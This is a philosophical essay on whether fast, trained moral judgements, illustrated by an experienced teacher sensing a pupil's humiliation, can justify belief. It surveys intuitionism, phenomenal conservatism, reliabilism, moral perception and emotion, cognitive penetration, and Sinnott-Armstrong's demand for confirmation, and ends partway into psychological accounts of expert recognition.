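# Whether trained rapid moral judgements can justify belief

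## Rapid moral judgement and what it takes to justify a belief

A rapid moral judgement is a verdict on an act or a person that comes to mind without conscious reasoning. Everyone makes such judgements, and people with long experience of a classroom or a hospital ward make them about things a newcomer would not notice. Philosophers have long argued over whether these verdicts can amount to knowledge. Bedke's 2026 encyclopedia entry, *Intuitionism in Ethics*, starts its account with Samuel Clarke, who in 1706 called certain moral duties self-evident. Psychologists took up the subject later, to find out how people arrive at their verdicts. Whether anyone ought to believe the verdicts, and how training bears on that, are further questions.

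Suppose an experienced teacher is watching a colleague's lesson. The colleague makes a joke about a boy's answer. The class laughs, the boy laughs too, and the lesson goes on. The teacher sees at once that the joke has humiliated him. She is sure of it, but if asked, she could not say what had shown it. Perhaps his laugh came a little late, or perhaps it was something about his hands.

Her judgement has two parts, which she forms together. The first is that the boy is ashamed and is hiding it, and the second, a moral judgement, is that the colleague has treated him badly. The boy can confirm that he was ashamed, if he ever chooses to talk about it. But reporting his feelings would not settle the moral part, since a pupil may be hurt by a fair remark or unaffected by a cruel one.

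### Three things called intuition

The everyday word for what the teacher has is "intuition", but the word is too broad. In an old use, it refers to a faculty, a special power of the mind alongside sight and reasoning. Hardly any philosopher now believes in such a power, so Kauppinen (2012), in *Moral Intuition in Philosophy and Psychology*, sets that use aside and asks which mental state people mean by the word. The answer varies from person to person.

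Psychologists mostly use "intuition" to mean a belief that a person forms without conscious inference. Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, defines a moral intuition as a moral judgement that appears suddenly in consciousness with a feeling of good or bad, and the person is not aware of having searched, weighed evidence or inferred anything. Following David Hume, he compares this process to aesthetic judgement. His best-known example is a story about a brother and sister who have sex once, use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and come to no harm. Most people say straight away that it was wrong. They then offer reasons that the story has already ruled out, and many end by saying that they cannot explain it but just know. Haidt insists that his account describes how people judge and does not recommend judging that way.

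By this definition the teacher has an intuition, but so does anyone who immediately understands a sentence in their own language or dislikes a stranger because of a stereotype. Kauppinen emphasizes that some fast, unconscious processes nearly always produce true beliefs, while others go wrong in predictable ways. We therefore can't judge a belief's quality just from the fact that it came quickly and unbidden.

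Many philosophers instead mean a seeming, the state in which something appears true to a person, whether or not she believes it. The standard illustration is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which one of two equal lines still looks longer to someone who has measured both. Bedke gives a moral example. Taking a healthy person's organs to save five others may still seem wrong to a convinced consequentialist, who holds that the right act is the one with the best results, even though he doesn't believe it is wrong. The same could happen to the teacher. If the colleague persuaded her that the boy had asked for the teasing, she might give up her belief, yet the scene, as she remembers it, would still look like a humiliation. Some philosophers doubt that this extra state exists. David Lewis, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012), held that our intuitions are "simply opinions".

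That entry also distinguishes intuitions from the quick verdicts of nurses who sense that a newborn has an infection and fire-fighters who foresee how a blaze will develop. It reserves "intuition" for cases like this one: when one considers whether torturing a sentient being for fun is wrong, it seems true that it is. On one view the entry discusses, people with suitable training simply perceive that a child is ill, much as anyone perceives that something is red. The teacher's grasp of the boy's shame looks like the nurse's perception, while her conviction that one should not shame a child for a laugh looks more like the torture example.

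A third group, the moral philosophers who work by reflective equilibrium, start from considered judgements about cases and adjust these and general principles to one another until they fit. John Rawls set out the conditions for a considered judgement in his *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). The case must be a real conflict of interests. The judge must have nothing to fear or gain from the verdict, must have looked carefully into the facts and given everyone concerned a fair chance to speak, and must feel certain. Other competent judges must reach the same verdict on similar cases. The verdict must also be "intuitive", by which Rawls meant that the judge did not reach it by consciously and systematically applying ethical principles, since a judgement reached by applying a principle cannot fairly test that principle. None of these conditions concerns speed. The teacher's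 verdict at the back of the room is intuitive in this sense, but it is not a considered judgement because she has not yet asked anybody anything. By the evening, after she has talked to the boy and the colleague, she may hold a considered judgement with the same content. Even then she need not be able to give her reasons, because on Rawls's account a considered judgement states only a preference in view of the facts.

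Much of the confusion between the disciplines comes from the word "immediate". Psychologists use it to mean that a judgement was quick, while philosophers, Kauppinen explains, use it to mean that a belief's justification does not depend on another belief. An immediate belief in the philosophers' sense may take an afternoon's thought to reach. Robert Audi, a leading defender of moral intuition, says that an intuition can be a conclusion of reflection but not of inference. Experiments on snap reactions therefore do not automatically bear on seemings or considered judgements. It is safest to use those names, and to keep "intuition" for a rapid judgement, or the impression behind it, when asking whether it gives anyone a reason to believe.

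### Having a reason

A visitor sitting next to the teacher thinks that every classroom joke humiliates somebody. He too believes that this one has humiliated the boy, and he is right. But he would have believed it whatever had happened in the room, so he is right only by luck. A belief is justified when the person holds it for a good reason, and his is not. A justified belief can also be false. If the boy and the colleague had rehearsed the joke together, the teacher would be wrong, but she might still have had good reason for her belief.

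Her reason gives her what philosophers call prima facie justification, which stands unless a defeater removes or weakens it. If the teacher hears about the rehearsal, she has evidence that her belief is false (a rebutting defeater). If a friend instead tells her that she has been hostile to this colleague all term and winces at whatever he says, she has a reason to stop relying on her impression, but no evidence that the boy is fine. Epistemologists call this an undercutting defeater. A defeater can itself be defeated, as when she looks up her notes on the colleague's lessons and finds that she praised four out of five. Nathan Ballantyne and Joshua Thurow, whose argument Bedke reports, hold that in such a case the original impression regains its force. The notes remove an objection to the impression but don't replace it with an argument.

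Their claim relies on a distinction between inferential and non-inferential justification. A belief is inferentially justified when its support comes from another belief. For example, if the head of the school reads a complaint from the boy and concludes that the joke humiliated him, the head's belief depends on the belief that the complaint is honest, and loses its justification if that belief does. A belief is non-inferentially justified when it is justified without the support of other beliefs. If the teacher's belief rests on a seeming, the seeming needs no further justification, because a person can't be justified or unjustified in having one. Bedke calls such states "unjustified justifiers".

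He also concedes that it is not entirely clear what an inference is, and rapid judgements illustrate the difficulty. Suppose the teacher's impression depends on her having known for a year that the boy is ashamed of his stammer. She does not think of this during the lesson, but if she had no good reason to believe it, her verdict would lose some of its support. Her judgement is then rapid and involves no conscious reasoning, yet its support is still partly inferential. An unconscious process can also be rational. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* gives the example of simple arithmetic, much of which people do unconsciously but no less rationally.

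A second teacher might have exactly the same impression, equally vivid, but have it because she sees slights everywhere. Neither teacher can tell from the inside which of the two she is. If justification depends on what a person can access when she reflects, they are equally justified. If it depends on whether the process that produced the belief tends to produce true beliefs, as reliabilism holds, only the first teacher is justified. A well-known thought experiment counts against requiring reliability. Many philosophers think that people deceived about everything by a demon would be as justified in their beliefs as we are in ours. But one may reasonably want justification to depend on more than how things seem from the inside.

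The dispute over whether justification requires reliability has limited importance for the study of training, because evidence about how often trained judges go wrong bears on both positions. For reliabilists, the error rate matters whether or not anyone knows it. Philosophers who reject the reliability requirement typically accept, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that good reason to think a source unreliable defeats whatever justification the source would otherwise give, so for them the error rate matters once the judge learns of it.

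### What training could contribute

The teacher has spent twenty years in classrooms. We can see what that experience adds by comparing her with a trainee in his first week who, improbably, has the same impression just as strongly. If she has a reason to believe that the joke humiliated the boy and he has none, training creates the justification. If both have a reason but hers is better, training strengthens the justification. If his reason is exactly as good as hers, her experience does nothing to justify her own belief, and only gives other people grounds for trusting her that they lack for trusting him.

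The word "improbably" matters here because in a real lesson the trainee would most likely notice nothing. Training is then the cause of the teacher's having an impression at all, but it does not follow that training creates the justification. A short-sighted man needs his glasses to read the number on a bus, but his reason for believing that it is the 42 may still be just that he sees a 42. Someone who thinks that seemings justify by themselves can likewise say that training causes the seeming but is no part of what makes it a reason.

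Other people's grounds for trust have a different structure. Say the head has kept a note of twenty earlier occasions on which the teacher reported something of the sort, and that in eighteen of them the pupil's own account later bore her out. The head can argue from the record to the present case. This argument is inferential through and through, and it needs no view about whether the teacher's impression justified the teacher. It would go through if she had forgotten all twenty occasions. It would go through for a thermometer, which has no beliefs to justify. (The record has a gap, however: the eighteen confirmations concern what pupils felt, and tell the head nothing directly about whether anyone acted wrongly.)

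Conversely, a teacher who has just moved to the school may have an excellent reason for her belief even though she has no record that anyone there can consult. A teacher who knows her own record can also reason from it just as the head does. Her belief then has two supports, the impression and an argument about the impression, and it is easy to mistake the strength of the argument for the strength of the impression.

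It also matters who counts as trained. Rawls identifies competent moral judges by general traits: normal intelligence, knowledge of the world and of the case, willingness to look for reasons on both sides and to reconsider, and the ability to imagine other people's interests as if they were one's own. He refuses to identify them by their verdicts or principles, because he wants to use the verdicts as evidence for principles and the argument would otherwise be circular. The same restriction applies in the school. If the head called teachers experienced only when they shared his opinion of classroom jokes, their agreement would not be evidence that he was right.

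### If there are no moral truths

Whether the teacher is right about the boy's shame depends on what the boy feels. Saying that she is right about the colleague's conduct suggests that there are moral facts, which moral realists believe and others deny. This inquiry does not require settling that dispute. Bedke treats the theory of how intuitions justify beliefs as separable from realism. For Rawls, the objectivity of moral knowledge depends on whether there is a reasonable method for validating and invalidating moral rules and decisions, not on whether "ideal value entities" exist. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes approaches that test moral judgement without assuming moral truth, by its consistency, the role of conscious reflection in it, or whether people can justify it to one another.

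A sceptic about moral truth can therefore ask whether the teacher's rapid judgements follow standards she would endorse. Suppose she believes, on reflection, that no teacher should embarrass a pupil to get a laugh. If she winces when a colleague she dislikes does it but smiles when her friend does, her reactions fail by her own standard, and the sceptic can say so without appealing to moral facts.

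Endorsement on reflection is a weaker test than truth. Kauppinen points out that people whose moral beliefs come from indoctrination can make those beliefs coherent and approve of the result. A realist can call such people mistaken, while the sceptic can say only that others would not endorse what they endorse. Calling moral judgement "reliable" can therefore mean, in a strong sense, that it tends to be true or, in a weak sense, that it tends to match what the judge would accept on reflection. If a judge's verdicts change when a question is merely reworded, that counts against their reliability in both senses, because the verdicts cannot all be true and hardly anyone endorses a standard that depends on wording.

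## Whether a judgement made without argument can justify

If the teacher has no argument for her verdict, then either something else justifies it or nothing does. Some philosophers think it is a mistake to look for something else. Kauppinen cites Timothy Williamson and Herman Cappelen, who hold that so-called intuitions are just beliefs or inclinations to believe, with no special standing. Their reasoning can be reconstructed as follows. Merely believing something is no reason to believe it, so an intuition that justifies must be more than a belief. But when we examine our intuitions, we find only beliefs and inclinations to believe. Intuitions therefore have no way of justifying that other beliefs lack.

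The teacher's verdict may still be justified even if the sceptic is right. She saw a late laugh, she knows the boy, and she has long believed that certain jokes hurt. If these support her verdict, it may be as well justified as any other belief, whether or not she can list them. For the sceptic, training has given her more knowledge and made her better at telling humiliation from teasing. He denies only that her impression adds further support, and anyone who disagrees has to say what it adds.

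### Self-evidence

W. D. Ross, the Oxford philosopher who gave intuitionism its classic modern form in 1930, compared basic moral truths to the axioms of mathematics. They need no proof, though they become evident only to people who have reached "sufficient mental maturity" and given them enough attention. Audi's more recent definition is that a proposition is self-evident when an adequate understanding of it is enough to justify believing it, and enough for knowledge if one believes it on the basis of that understanding. The argument then runs:

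1. Anyone who adequately understands a self-evident proposition has justification for believing it, without further evidence.
2. Some moral propositions are self-evident, for example that there is a moral reason not to injure other people.
3. The teacher adequately understands some of these propositions.
4. She therefore has justification for believing them, without argument.

A self-evident proposition need not be obvious, since understanding it may take years. People who understand it may still deny it because of indoctrination, a bad theory or self-interest. Training can deepen this understanding. A trainee teacher can recite "never humiliate a child for a laugh" while barely understanding it. After twenty years she understands it better, because she knows what humiliation does to a child and how it differs from teasing. Her experience puts her in a position to believe the principle without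 evidence, rather than serving as evidence for it.

But the teacher's verdict was about one joke, and however well she understands the proposition that this joke humiliated this boy, she must look at the boy to find out whether it is true. The moral half of her verdict is hardly more likely to be self-evident. Ross thought that the self-evident moral truths are principles, such as those of keeping one's word and not injuring others. Each names a consideration that always counts for or against an act, but what a person ought to do in the end depends on how the considerations weigh against one another. Most intuitionists agree with him that verdicts on particular cases cannot be self-evident. H. A. Prichard disagreed, writing that if I cannot see that I ought to pay this debt, I shall not see that I ought to pay a debt. If he was right, the teacher learned her principle from cases like this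 one, but she would still have to observe that the boy was ashamed.

Kauppinen finds it very hard to explain how merely understanding the claim that injuring people is wrong could show it to be true. Anyone who understands the word "vixen" knows that no vixen is male, because being female is part of what the word means, but the wrongness of injuring people does not seem to follow from the meaning of "injure" in the same way. In *The epistemic value of intuitive moral judgements*, Musschenga (2010) endorses Bedke's separate objection that, on Audi's view, nobody can have an intuition of something false. Suppose a second colleague finds it just as evident that a little shame does boys good. He and the teacher contradict each other, so at most one of them has an intuition in Audi's sense. The other is mistaken about his or her own state of mind and may be unable to discover this by introspection.

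### Seemings and the bigot

Michael Huemer starts from what the teacher and that colleague have in common, namely that something seems true to each of them. He defines an intuition as a state of its seeming to a person that something is so, where the seeming does not depend on inference from other beliefs and comes from thinking about the matter, as opposed to perceiving, remembering or introspecting. Phenomenal conservatism supplies the main premise of his argument: if something seems true to a person, she has some justification for believing it, absent defeaters. It seems to the teacher that her colleague has wronged the boy. So far nothing has defeated that seeming. She therefore has some justification for believing it. (Strictly, she is looking at a classroom as well as thinking, so part of her seeming is sensory. Huemer treats sense experience and intuition as two kinds of appearance,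 which justify in the same way.)

Training appears to make no difference to this reason, so a trainee who has the same impression as the teacher, however unlikely that is, is equally justified. This is awkward for anyone who expected experience to count, and more awkward when the experience is of a bad kind.

Suppose a schoolmaster grew up among people who despised the families across the river. He picked up their contempt from his elders' faces, without any argument, and has exercised it daily in thirty years of teaching. When a child from across the river answers back, it immediately and vividly seems to him that the child deserves to be shamed in front of the class. He has no argument for this belief and no doubts about it. Huemer's premises imply that he too has some justification for it. Critics find this absurd and reject phenomenal conservatism because of it.

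Huemer could reply in several ways. He can stress the words "absent defeaters". Most bigots have heard the child's side of the story, or know decent people who see no insolence where the bigots do, and so have reasons to distrust themselves. But a man who has never left a village in which everyone agrees with him may have no such reasons. Huemer can also appeal to his definition of intuition. If the schoolmaster's seeming depends on an inference from his belief that these children are insolent, it is not an intuition. This answers some cases, but it makes the history of a seeming relevant, including the history of the teacher's.

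His remaining option is to accept that the schoolmaster has some justification for a false belief, though this hardly entitles the schoolmaster to shame anyone. He can add that a critic who denies even this much justification should say what the schoolmaster ought to believe instead, when everything available to him points one way. This position is consistent, but "justified" then means something like "reasonable, given how things look to him", and anyone who wants to know whether training improves moral judgement will have to ask for more than justification in this sense.

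The philosopher of perception Susanna Siegel gives a reason to think the history matters directly. Jill's belief that Jack is angry makes his face look angry to her, and she then takes that look as further support for the belief. This seems circular. If the belief was badly founded, the experience inherits the fault and does not make the belief any better founded. Philosophers call this kind of influence on experience cognitive penetration. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Penetrability of Perception* gives the example of a parent who wants a tall daughter and so sees her as taller than she is, and it notes that such possibilities challenge the idea that experience has a built-in power to justify. The schoolmaster's case has the same structure, since he expects insolence, sees it, and counts each sighting as confirmation.

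Siegel does not condemn every influence of belief on experience. Milona remarks in *On the Epistemological Significance of Value Perception* that a wood will naturally look different to a trained botanist than to a lay person. Nobody accuses the botanist of circularity when she recognises a tree, presumably because what she learned about trees was sound. A phenomenal conservative can answer that Jill's history does not undermine her justification until she learns of it, when it becomes an undercutting defeater. That answer saves the principle but does not account for the fact that Jill gained nothing by looking at Jack, whether or not she ever finds out why.

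### Reliable training

Reliabilists hold that whether a belief is justified depends on its history. If the teacher's years in classrooms have made her judgements tend to be true, her verdict is justified, even if she cannot defend it and has never checked her record. On this view, training alone can justify a judgement. The trainee, who has the same impression by luck, is not justified. Nor is the schoolmaster, because his training taught him to judge wrongly.

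Good training is still not enough to justify a judgement. Musschenga borrows a distinction from Jonathan Kvanvig between trusting a person and trusting a process. If a friend who is good at identifying birds says that the speck overhead is a hawk, I have reason to think his belief is justified. But if I know that his binoculars are faulty, I have reason to doubt that it is. Similarly, if the teacher watched a lesson through a glass door, seeing the faces but hearing nothing, her excellent record with lessons she could hear would be little evidence that her judgement of this one was justified.

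The more serious difficulty concerns the premise that she is reliable about right and wrong, as distinct from who is upset. Musschenga gives a case in which we could test this. If a team of doctors agreed that a donor heart should go to whichever patient needs it most, we could compare the number of errors in their quick choices and their reasoned ones. But people disagree about the criteria for a right decision on, say, genetically modifying animals to produce medicines, and without agreed criteria nobody can establish afterwards that an intuitive judgement was better than a reasoned one. Russ Shafer-Landau, who defends a reliabilist account of moral belief, admits that he cannot say whether the processes we think reliable really are. He suggests a role for moral exemplars, but grants that people in a pluralistic society will continue to disagree about who the exemplars are.

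The philosopher John Symons concludes that we may treat intuition as a guide to truth only if we have further beliefs about its reliability. A reliabilist should disagree, because this confuses having justification with being able to show that one has it. But reliabilism implies only that a trained person's verdict is justified if her training made her moral judgements reliable, and it gives the reliabilist no special way to find out whether it did.

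Musschenga takes up a way of combining reliability with seemings that Bedke once proposed. After a heart specialist studies the symptoms and listens to the patient, it seems to him that there is a hole in a valve. This seeming justifies his belief only because he is competent. On this view, a layman's vivid hunch about a valve would not justify belief, because he lacks that competence. Bedke did not extend the idea to moral intuitions because he thought they were not driven by competence. His reason was that two people can disagree about right and wrong while each grants that the other has full command of the concepts.

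Musschenga disagrees because some moral concepts, such as torture and cruelty, both describe an act and evaluate it. Philosophers call these thick concepts. Nobody can list in advance all the features that could make an act torture. To apply the concept to a new case, people have to grasp its point, and they can do this well or badly. John and Jim may agree on every fact about sleep deprivation and still disagree over whether it is torture, because they understand the point of the concept differently. Humiliation is plausibly another thick concept. A trainee who noticed the late laugh and the restless hands might still not know whether they amounted to humiliation or ordinary embarrassment, and experience could teach him to tell the difference.

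However, Väyrynen (2017) warns in *Doubts about Moral Perception* that it is controversial whether thick words are evaluative in content. If "humiliation" is purely descriptive, training has taught the teacher to recognise a kind of event, and her judgement that the event is wrong does not depend on that skill. John and Jim are also a problem for Musschenga, because if both are competent, this kind of competence does not guarantee the right answer.

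### Seeing it and feeling it

People say that they can see that an act is cruel, and some philosophers take them literally. Gilbert Harman gives the example of turning a corner and finding young hoodlums setting fire to a cat. You can see that this is wrong without having to work it out. The argument from such cases begins with the premise that perceptual experience justifies beliefs without help from other beliefs. If some perceptual experiences represent acts as wrong, some moral beliefs are justified in this way too.

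It is harder to settle whether any perceptual experience does represent an act as wrong. One argument compares two observers, whom Väyrynen calls Norma and Alex. Both see and hear the burning cat. Norma is revolted, and the act strikes her as bad. Alex, who cannot feel empathy, recognises the cat's distress from its behaviour and cries, then applies a norm he has learned to work out that the act is bad. Their experiences as a whole plainly differ. Defenders of moral perception explain the difference by saying that Norma perceives the badness and Alex does not.

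Väyrynen thinks that training explains it better. Marie, a physicist, sees a trail of vapour bubbles in a cloud chamber, and it strikes her at once that a proton has gone by. She acquired this habit of judgement in the laboratory, and we need not suppose that protons figure in her visual experience. In another of his examples, Greg, a winemaker, says he tastes certain qualities in a wine and classifies it as fine on the basis of them, while Michael, a connoisseur, says he tastes the fineness itself. Väyrynen sees no reason to think Michael has any training or power of discrimination that Greg lacks, only that he reaches the verdict more immediately.

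Moreover, a street child's poverty strikes us as bad in a photograph as well as in the street, and an assault can strike us as wrong when we only imagine it or hear it described. A single ability would cover all these cases, whereas a defender of moral perception needs a second ability for cases where there is nothing to perceive. Väyrynen therefore treats typical moral "seeing" as an implicit, habitual step in thought from what a person perceives to a moral verdict. The person's background beliefs and trained feelings make this step easy. This account fits the teacher uncomfortably well, since she may have taken the step so often that she no longer notices it.

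Whether anyone literally perceives wrongness may not matter for justification. Milona discusses a case of Robert Audi's in which a drunken husband slaps his wife because she has asked him to stop drinking. A customer in the bar may experience the slap as wrong, and so may someone who vividly imagines the scene. Milona argues that the two have the same kind of experience and, in general, equally good support for their beliefs. If imagining can justify as well as seeing, the justification does not come from eyesight. He considers an exception, in which a woman who has pleasantly imagined killing her rival may grasp how bad it is only when he lies dying in front of her. But the vividness of the scene gives her this insight, and would do so whether or not wrongness could be seen.

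In *Moral Experience*, Hutton argues that these moral experiences are emotions. His main example, from Richard Werner, is Fred, a utilitarian who has considered the objection that his theory would sometimes permit slavery and is no longer troubled by it. Fred then watches *Roots*, the 1977 television drama about American slavery, and immediately abandons utilitarianism because he finds it obvious that slavery is wrong. Hutton observes that a typical viewer in Fred's position would feel horror and anguish. He adds that the moral experience disappears if we imagine Fred without these emotions, but remains if we keep them and remove the sight of slavery. He thinks the simplest explanation is that the emotion is the experience.

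Defenders of emotion draw a parallel with the senses to argue that emotion can justify belief. An experience that presents the world as a certain way gives some reason to believe that it is that way. Indignation at a harsh punishment presents the punishment as unjust, so it gives some reason to believe that the punishment is unjust. Milona (2016), in *Taking the Perceptual Analogy Seriously*, defends an ambitious version of this view, on which all substantive knowledge of value rests on emotion much as empirical knowledge rests on perception.

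András Szigeti objects that emotions are an unpromising foundation for beliefs about value because they can persist against our best judgement, as when a person strapped safely into a harness is still afraid of falling. He doubts that anything so resistant to correction can be the final authority on value. *Taking the Perceptual Analogy Seriously* replies that perceptions can persist in the same way. The lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal after we measure them, yet we rely on further perceptions when we judge them equal. Similarly, when we overrule an emotion, we may be relying on beliefs about value that other emotions support. This reply meets Szigeti's objection as he states it, but the analogy is imperfect. Väyrynen observes that a person who doubts a moral appearance usually tries to imagine the situation from another point of view, or looks for a relevant fact she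 has overlooked, rather than looking again. This is how one would check one's thinking.

On the emotional view, training a moral judge means educating her feelings, and that education can go wrong. *Taking the Perceptual Analogy Seriously* allows that an emotion may be indirectly unjustified because of how a person cultivated it. Its example is someone who unwisely gets into the habit of playing video games for hours and is then sad whenever she cannot. One could criticise the schoolmaster's contempt on the same grounds. Kauppinen trusts only emotions that people feel from what David Hume called the common point of view, which one reaches by sympathising impartially with everyone the act affects. Whether the teacher's wince is respectable evidence then depends on whether she would also have winced if a friend of hers had made the joke about a boy she disliked.

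### When earlier beliefs shaped the impression

Imagine that in the teacher's second year an older colleague told her that a joke about a stammer is cruel even if the child laughs. She believed him and watched out for such jokes, and in time she forgot the conversation. Now she sees cruelty in them immediately. Her impression may give her a new reason to believe that the joke was cruel, or she may have only the support that her old belief already had.

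Milona quotes a useful definition from Robert Cowan. One state epistemically depends on another, with respect to a certain content, if the other must itself be justified, or able to justify, in order for the first to be so. This is different from needing the other state as a cause. Our ability to do mathematics, in Milona's example, probably depends on our having had some sense experiences, but those experiences are not what justifies mathematical beliefs. With the definition in hand, the objection runs:

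1. Moral seemings arise only in people whose earlier moral beliefs have shaped their responses.
2. If a belief has shaped a seeming in this way, the seeming can justify only if the belief was justified.
3. Moral seemings therefore depend epistemically on earlier moral beliefs, and the justification they give is not immediate.

Werner (2017), in *A Posteriori Ethical Intuitionism and the Problem of Cognitive Penetrability*, describes such influence as a serious threat to the view that perception can justify moral beliefs non-inferentially. In support of the first premise, Väyrynen points out that his revulsion at the burning cat depends partly on his belief that causing gratuitous suffering is normally wrong. He also offers anecdotal evidence that people who come to think eating meat is wrong often begin to see instances of meat-eating differently.

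Fred looks like a counterexample. His considered beliefs allowed that slavery could be permissible, and his experience contradicted them. Nicholas Sturgeon explains this by saying that Fred must have unconsciously held anti-utilitarian principles all along, which Hutton thinks is uncharitable to Fred and to everyone else who has changed an ethical view. But Sturgeon's suggestion is not far-fetched. Most people learn that slavery is wrong long before they read any utilitarians, and feelings can persist after the beliefs that formed them have changed. Väyrynen discusses someone who still feels disgust at homosexual affection long after concluding that there is nothing wrong with it. Fred's case is therefore good evidence that a moral seeming need not follow a person's present beliefs, but much weaker evidence that past beliefs played no part in it.

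The second premise is easier to resist, because beliefs can shape seemings in different ways. The teacher's belief about stammers may have led her to watch the boy's hands. If so, the justification she gets from what she saw there does not depend on whether that belief was justified, just as a groundless tip-off does not undermine what a detective then sees through the window. But if the belief made her see cruelty whatever the boy's hands were doing, her seeming is only as good as the belief. Many trained judgements probably involve both kinds of influence. A defender of emotion can add that the earlier beliefs may also rest on experience, since the older colleague may have formed his opinion by wincing at a joke.

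Even if the objection succeeds completely, the teacher's verdict can still be justified, because inherited support can be very good. But the verdict is no longer independent evidence. If her belief that jokes about stammers are cruel produced today's impression, she cannot offer that impression as fresh evidence for the belief. Doing so would be circular in the same way as Jill's reasoning, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to test moral principles against intuitions. The objection also implies that two equally accurate judges may have impressions of different evidential worth, because one learned mostly by being told what was cruel and the other mostly by watching what happened to children.

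### Sinnott-Armstrong's demand for confirmation

The views that give intuitions a standing of their own mostly allow that defeaters can take it away. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued in 2006 that in ethics the reasons for doubt are everywhere. Musschenga sets out his five conditions. A belief needs confirmation when the believer is partial; when people disagree and there is no independent reason to prefer one side; when emotion clouds the believer's judgement; when the circumstances are conducive to illusion; or when the belief comes from an unreliable or disreputable source. The argument can then take this form:

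1. If any of the five conditions holds, a believer is justified only if she has confirmation.
2. For moral beliefs in general, we can never reasonably assume that none of them holds.
3. Confirmation consists of support from other beliefs.
4. No moral belief is therefore justified non-inferentially.

The evidence for the second premise is uneven. Partiality is common in moral matters and hard to detect in oneself, so Sinnott-Armstrong thinks nobody may assume they are free of it. He allows that some moral disagreements would end if people cleared up their concepts and their facts, but it seems unlikely that all would. On emotion, he cites an experiment in which Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt used hypnosis to make people feel a pang of disgust at the word "take" or the word "often". When the participants later judged six stories, they tended to condemn the acts more strongly if the story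 contained their word, though the word has no bearing on how wrong an act is. But the stories were already mildly or moderately disgusting, and a change in how strongly people condemn something is less worrying than a change from approval to condemnation.

Sinnott-Armstrong also cites brain scans by Joshua Greene and colleagues. Areas associated with emotion were more active when people considered dilemmas such as whether to push a stranger off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley than when they considered whether to divert it with a switch. He suggests that emotion may be blocking people from considering all the relevant factors. A scan cannot show that, because emotion may equally be how people notice one of those factors. His category of illusion includes verdicts that vary with wording or order, and rules of thumb that people stretch beyond the cases they suit. "Do not play God" may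 be such a rule, and may explain much of the repugnance at cloning.

The teacher is in a poor position by these standards, because she has never liked the colleague, he says it was banter, and she winced. If she was a laughing stock at school, she has a further reason to wonder where her certainty comes from.

One reply is that a belief can need confirmation and still be justified non-inferentially, because what removes a doubt need not be what supports the belief. The teacher's notes on her colleague's earlier lessons are an example. Sinnott-Armstrong could answer that the teacher would not be justified without the notes. By Cowan's definition, he would be right to call this dependence, at least once the doubt arises. The intuitionist can still say that she could not have learned from the notes alone that the joke was cruel.

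A second reply is that premise 2 overgeneralises, because many moral beliefs can be open to distortion without all being equally suspect. Hardly anyone is partial about whether it is wrong to torture people for fun, and the verdict does not change with the order of the questions. This reply defends the belief about torture, but it does little to defend the judgement in the teacher example. Partiality and emotion are most likely to interfere with rapid verdicts on people we know, in scenes that arouse feeling, and these are also the verdicts for which we most often rely on experience.

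Kauppinen reports a reply from Mark van Roojen, who grants that intuitions may be unable to justify belief on their own but holds that they can when they cohere with other intuitions. The method compares only beliefs that rest on intellectual appearances, so it excludes at least some prejudices and received opinions. Van Roojen gives up the claim that a single intuition can serve as a foundation, but still treats intuitions as evidence with some credibility of their own.

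Musschenga finds Sinnott-Armstrong's conclusion "too drastic". He expects experienced moral judges to be keen to find out what distorts their intuitions. If a judge can show that she knows of such influences and has reconsidered her verdict in light of them, she may claim non-inferential justification for it, at least until someone produces evidence of a distortion she missed. He cites Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke's 1994 review of attempts to correct biased judgement, but its findings are only partly encouraging. In some studies people who knew about a bias eliminated it, but in others they corrected too little, too much or not at all. Even people who wanted to correct themselves often misjudged how much to do so. The teacher, knowing that she dislikes her colleague, might overcorrect and excuse a real cruelty.

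Musschenga says that a person may find on reflection that she cannot justify a verdict further and does not need to. The verdict then has for her what he calls "a sense of non-inferential credibility". He argues that this claim is more plausible if we regard moral judges as experts. He takes his model from Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, for whom a moral expert is anyone who has had a normal, successful moral education, just as anyone with a driving licence counts as an expert driver. Musschenga adds that a licence does not make someone a racing driver, and that professional life calls for further training, which the teacher has had.

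But the sense of credibility can do little to justify a judgement, because the schoolmaster has it too and may still have it after an evening's reflection. He differs from the teacher in that her moral education succeeded and his did not. Musschenga concedes that we often do not know whether a particular person's education was successful, and people from different moral traditions will measure success differently. For the head of the school, the teacher's expertise is a premise in an argument about her. Her expertise can give her own verdict non-inferential credibility only by being real, whether or not she thinks about it, just as the specialist's competence supports his diagnosis.

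Intuitionists therefore have to concede that the teacher cannot rely on her impression alone once she realises that she may be partial, or hears the colleague's side of the story. Any immediate justification she had may have lasted only until the conversation in the staff room. But Sinnott-Armstrong's demand for confirmation is hard to meet with non-moral evidence alone. The boy's tears, for example, would confirm only that he was hurt. If other moral beliefs must supply the rest of the confirmation, they need confirming too. Sinnott-Armstrong must then accept that some moral beliefs have a little justification before anything confirms them, that beliefs with no justification of their own can gain it by agreeing with one another, or that no moral belief is justified.

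## How practice turns experience into rapid judgement

The history of the teacher's verdict may affect whether it is justified, so we need to know how twenty years of lessons produce a judgement that takes about a second. Psychologists have two main explanations. One is that she recognises a kind of scene she has met before, and the other is that repeated experience has attached a bad feeling to a kind of act. Both may be true, since she could recognise the scene and then have the feeling she has learned to associate with it. But the explanations differ on how much her reasoning still contributes to her reaction when she winces.

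### Recognition

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) adopts Herbert Simon's definition of expert intuition. A situation provides a cue, the cue gives the expert access to information stored in memory, and that information supplies the answer. Simon wrote that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A small child recognises a dog in this way without being able to say how it differs from a cat. Kahneman and Klein think that a nurse who can tell that a newborn is gravely ill recognises the illness in the same way.

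On this account, the teacher has met many pupils over the years who laugh at jokes about themselves, and she has often found out later how they felt. She has stored patterns from these cases, such as a late laugh together with restless hands. When part of what she sees in her colleague's lesson matches one of these patterns, what she has stored with it comes to mind, namely that the child is ashamed and that somebody has done this to him. She is aware of the answer but not of the matching, which is why she can be so sure and yet say so little about how she knows.

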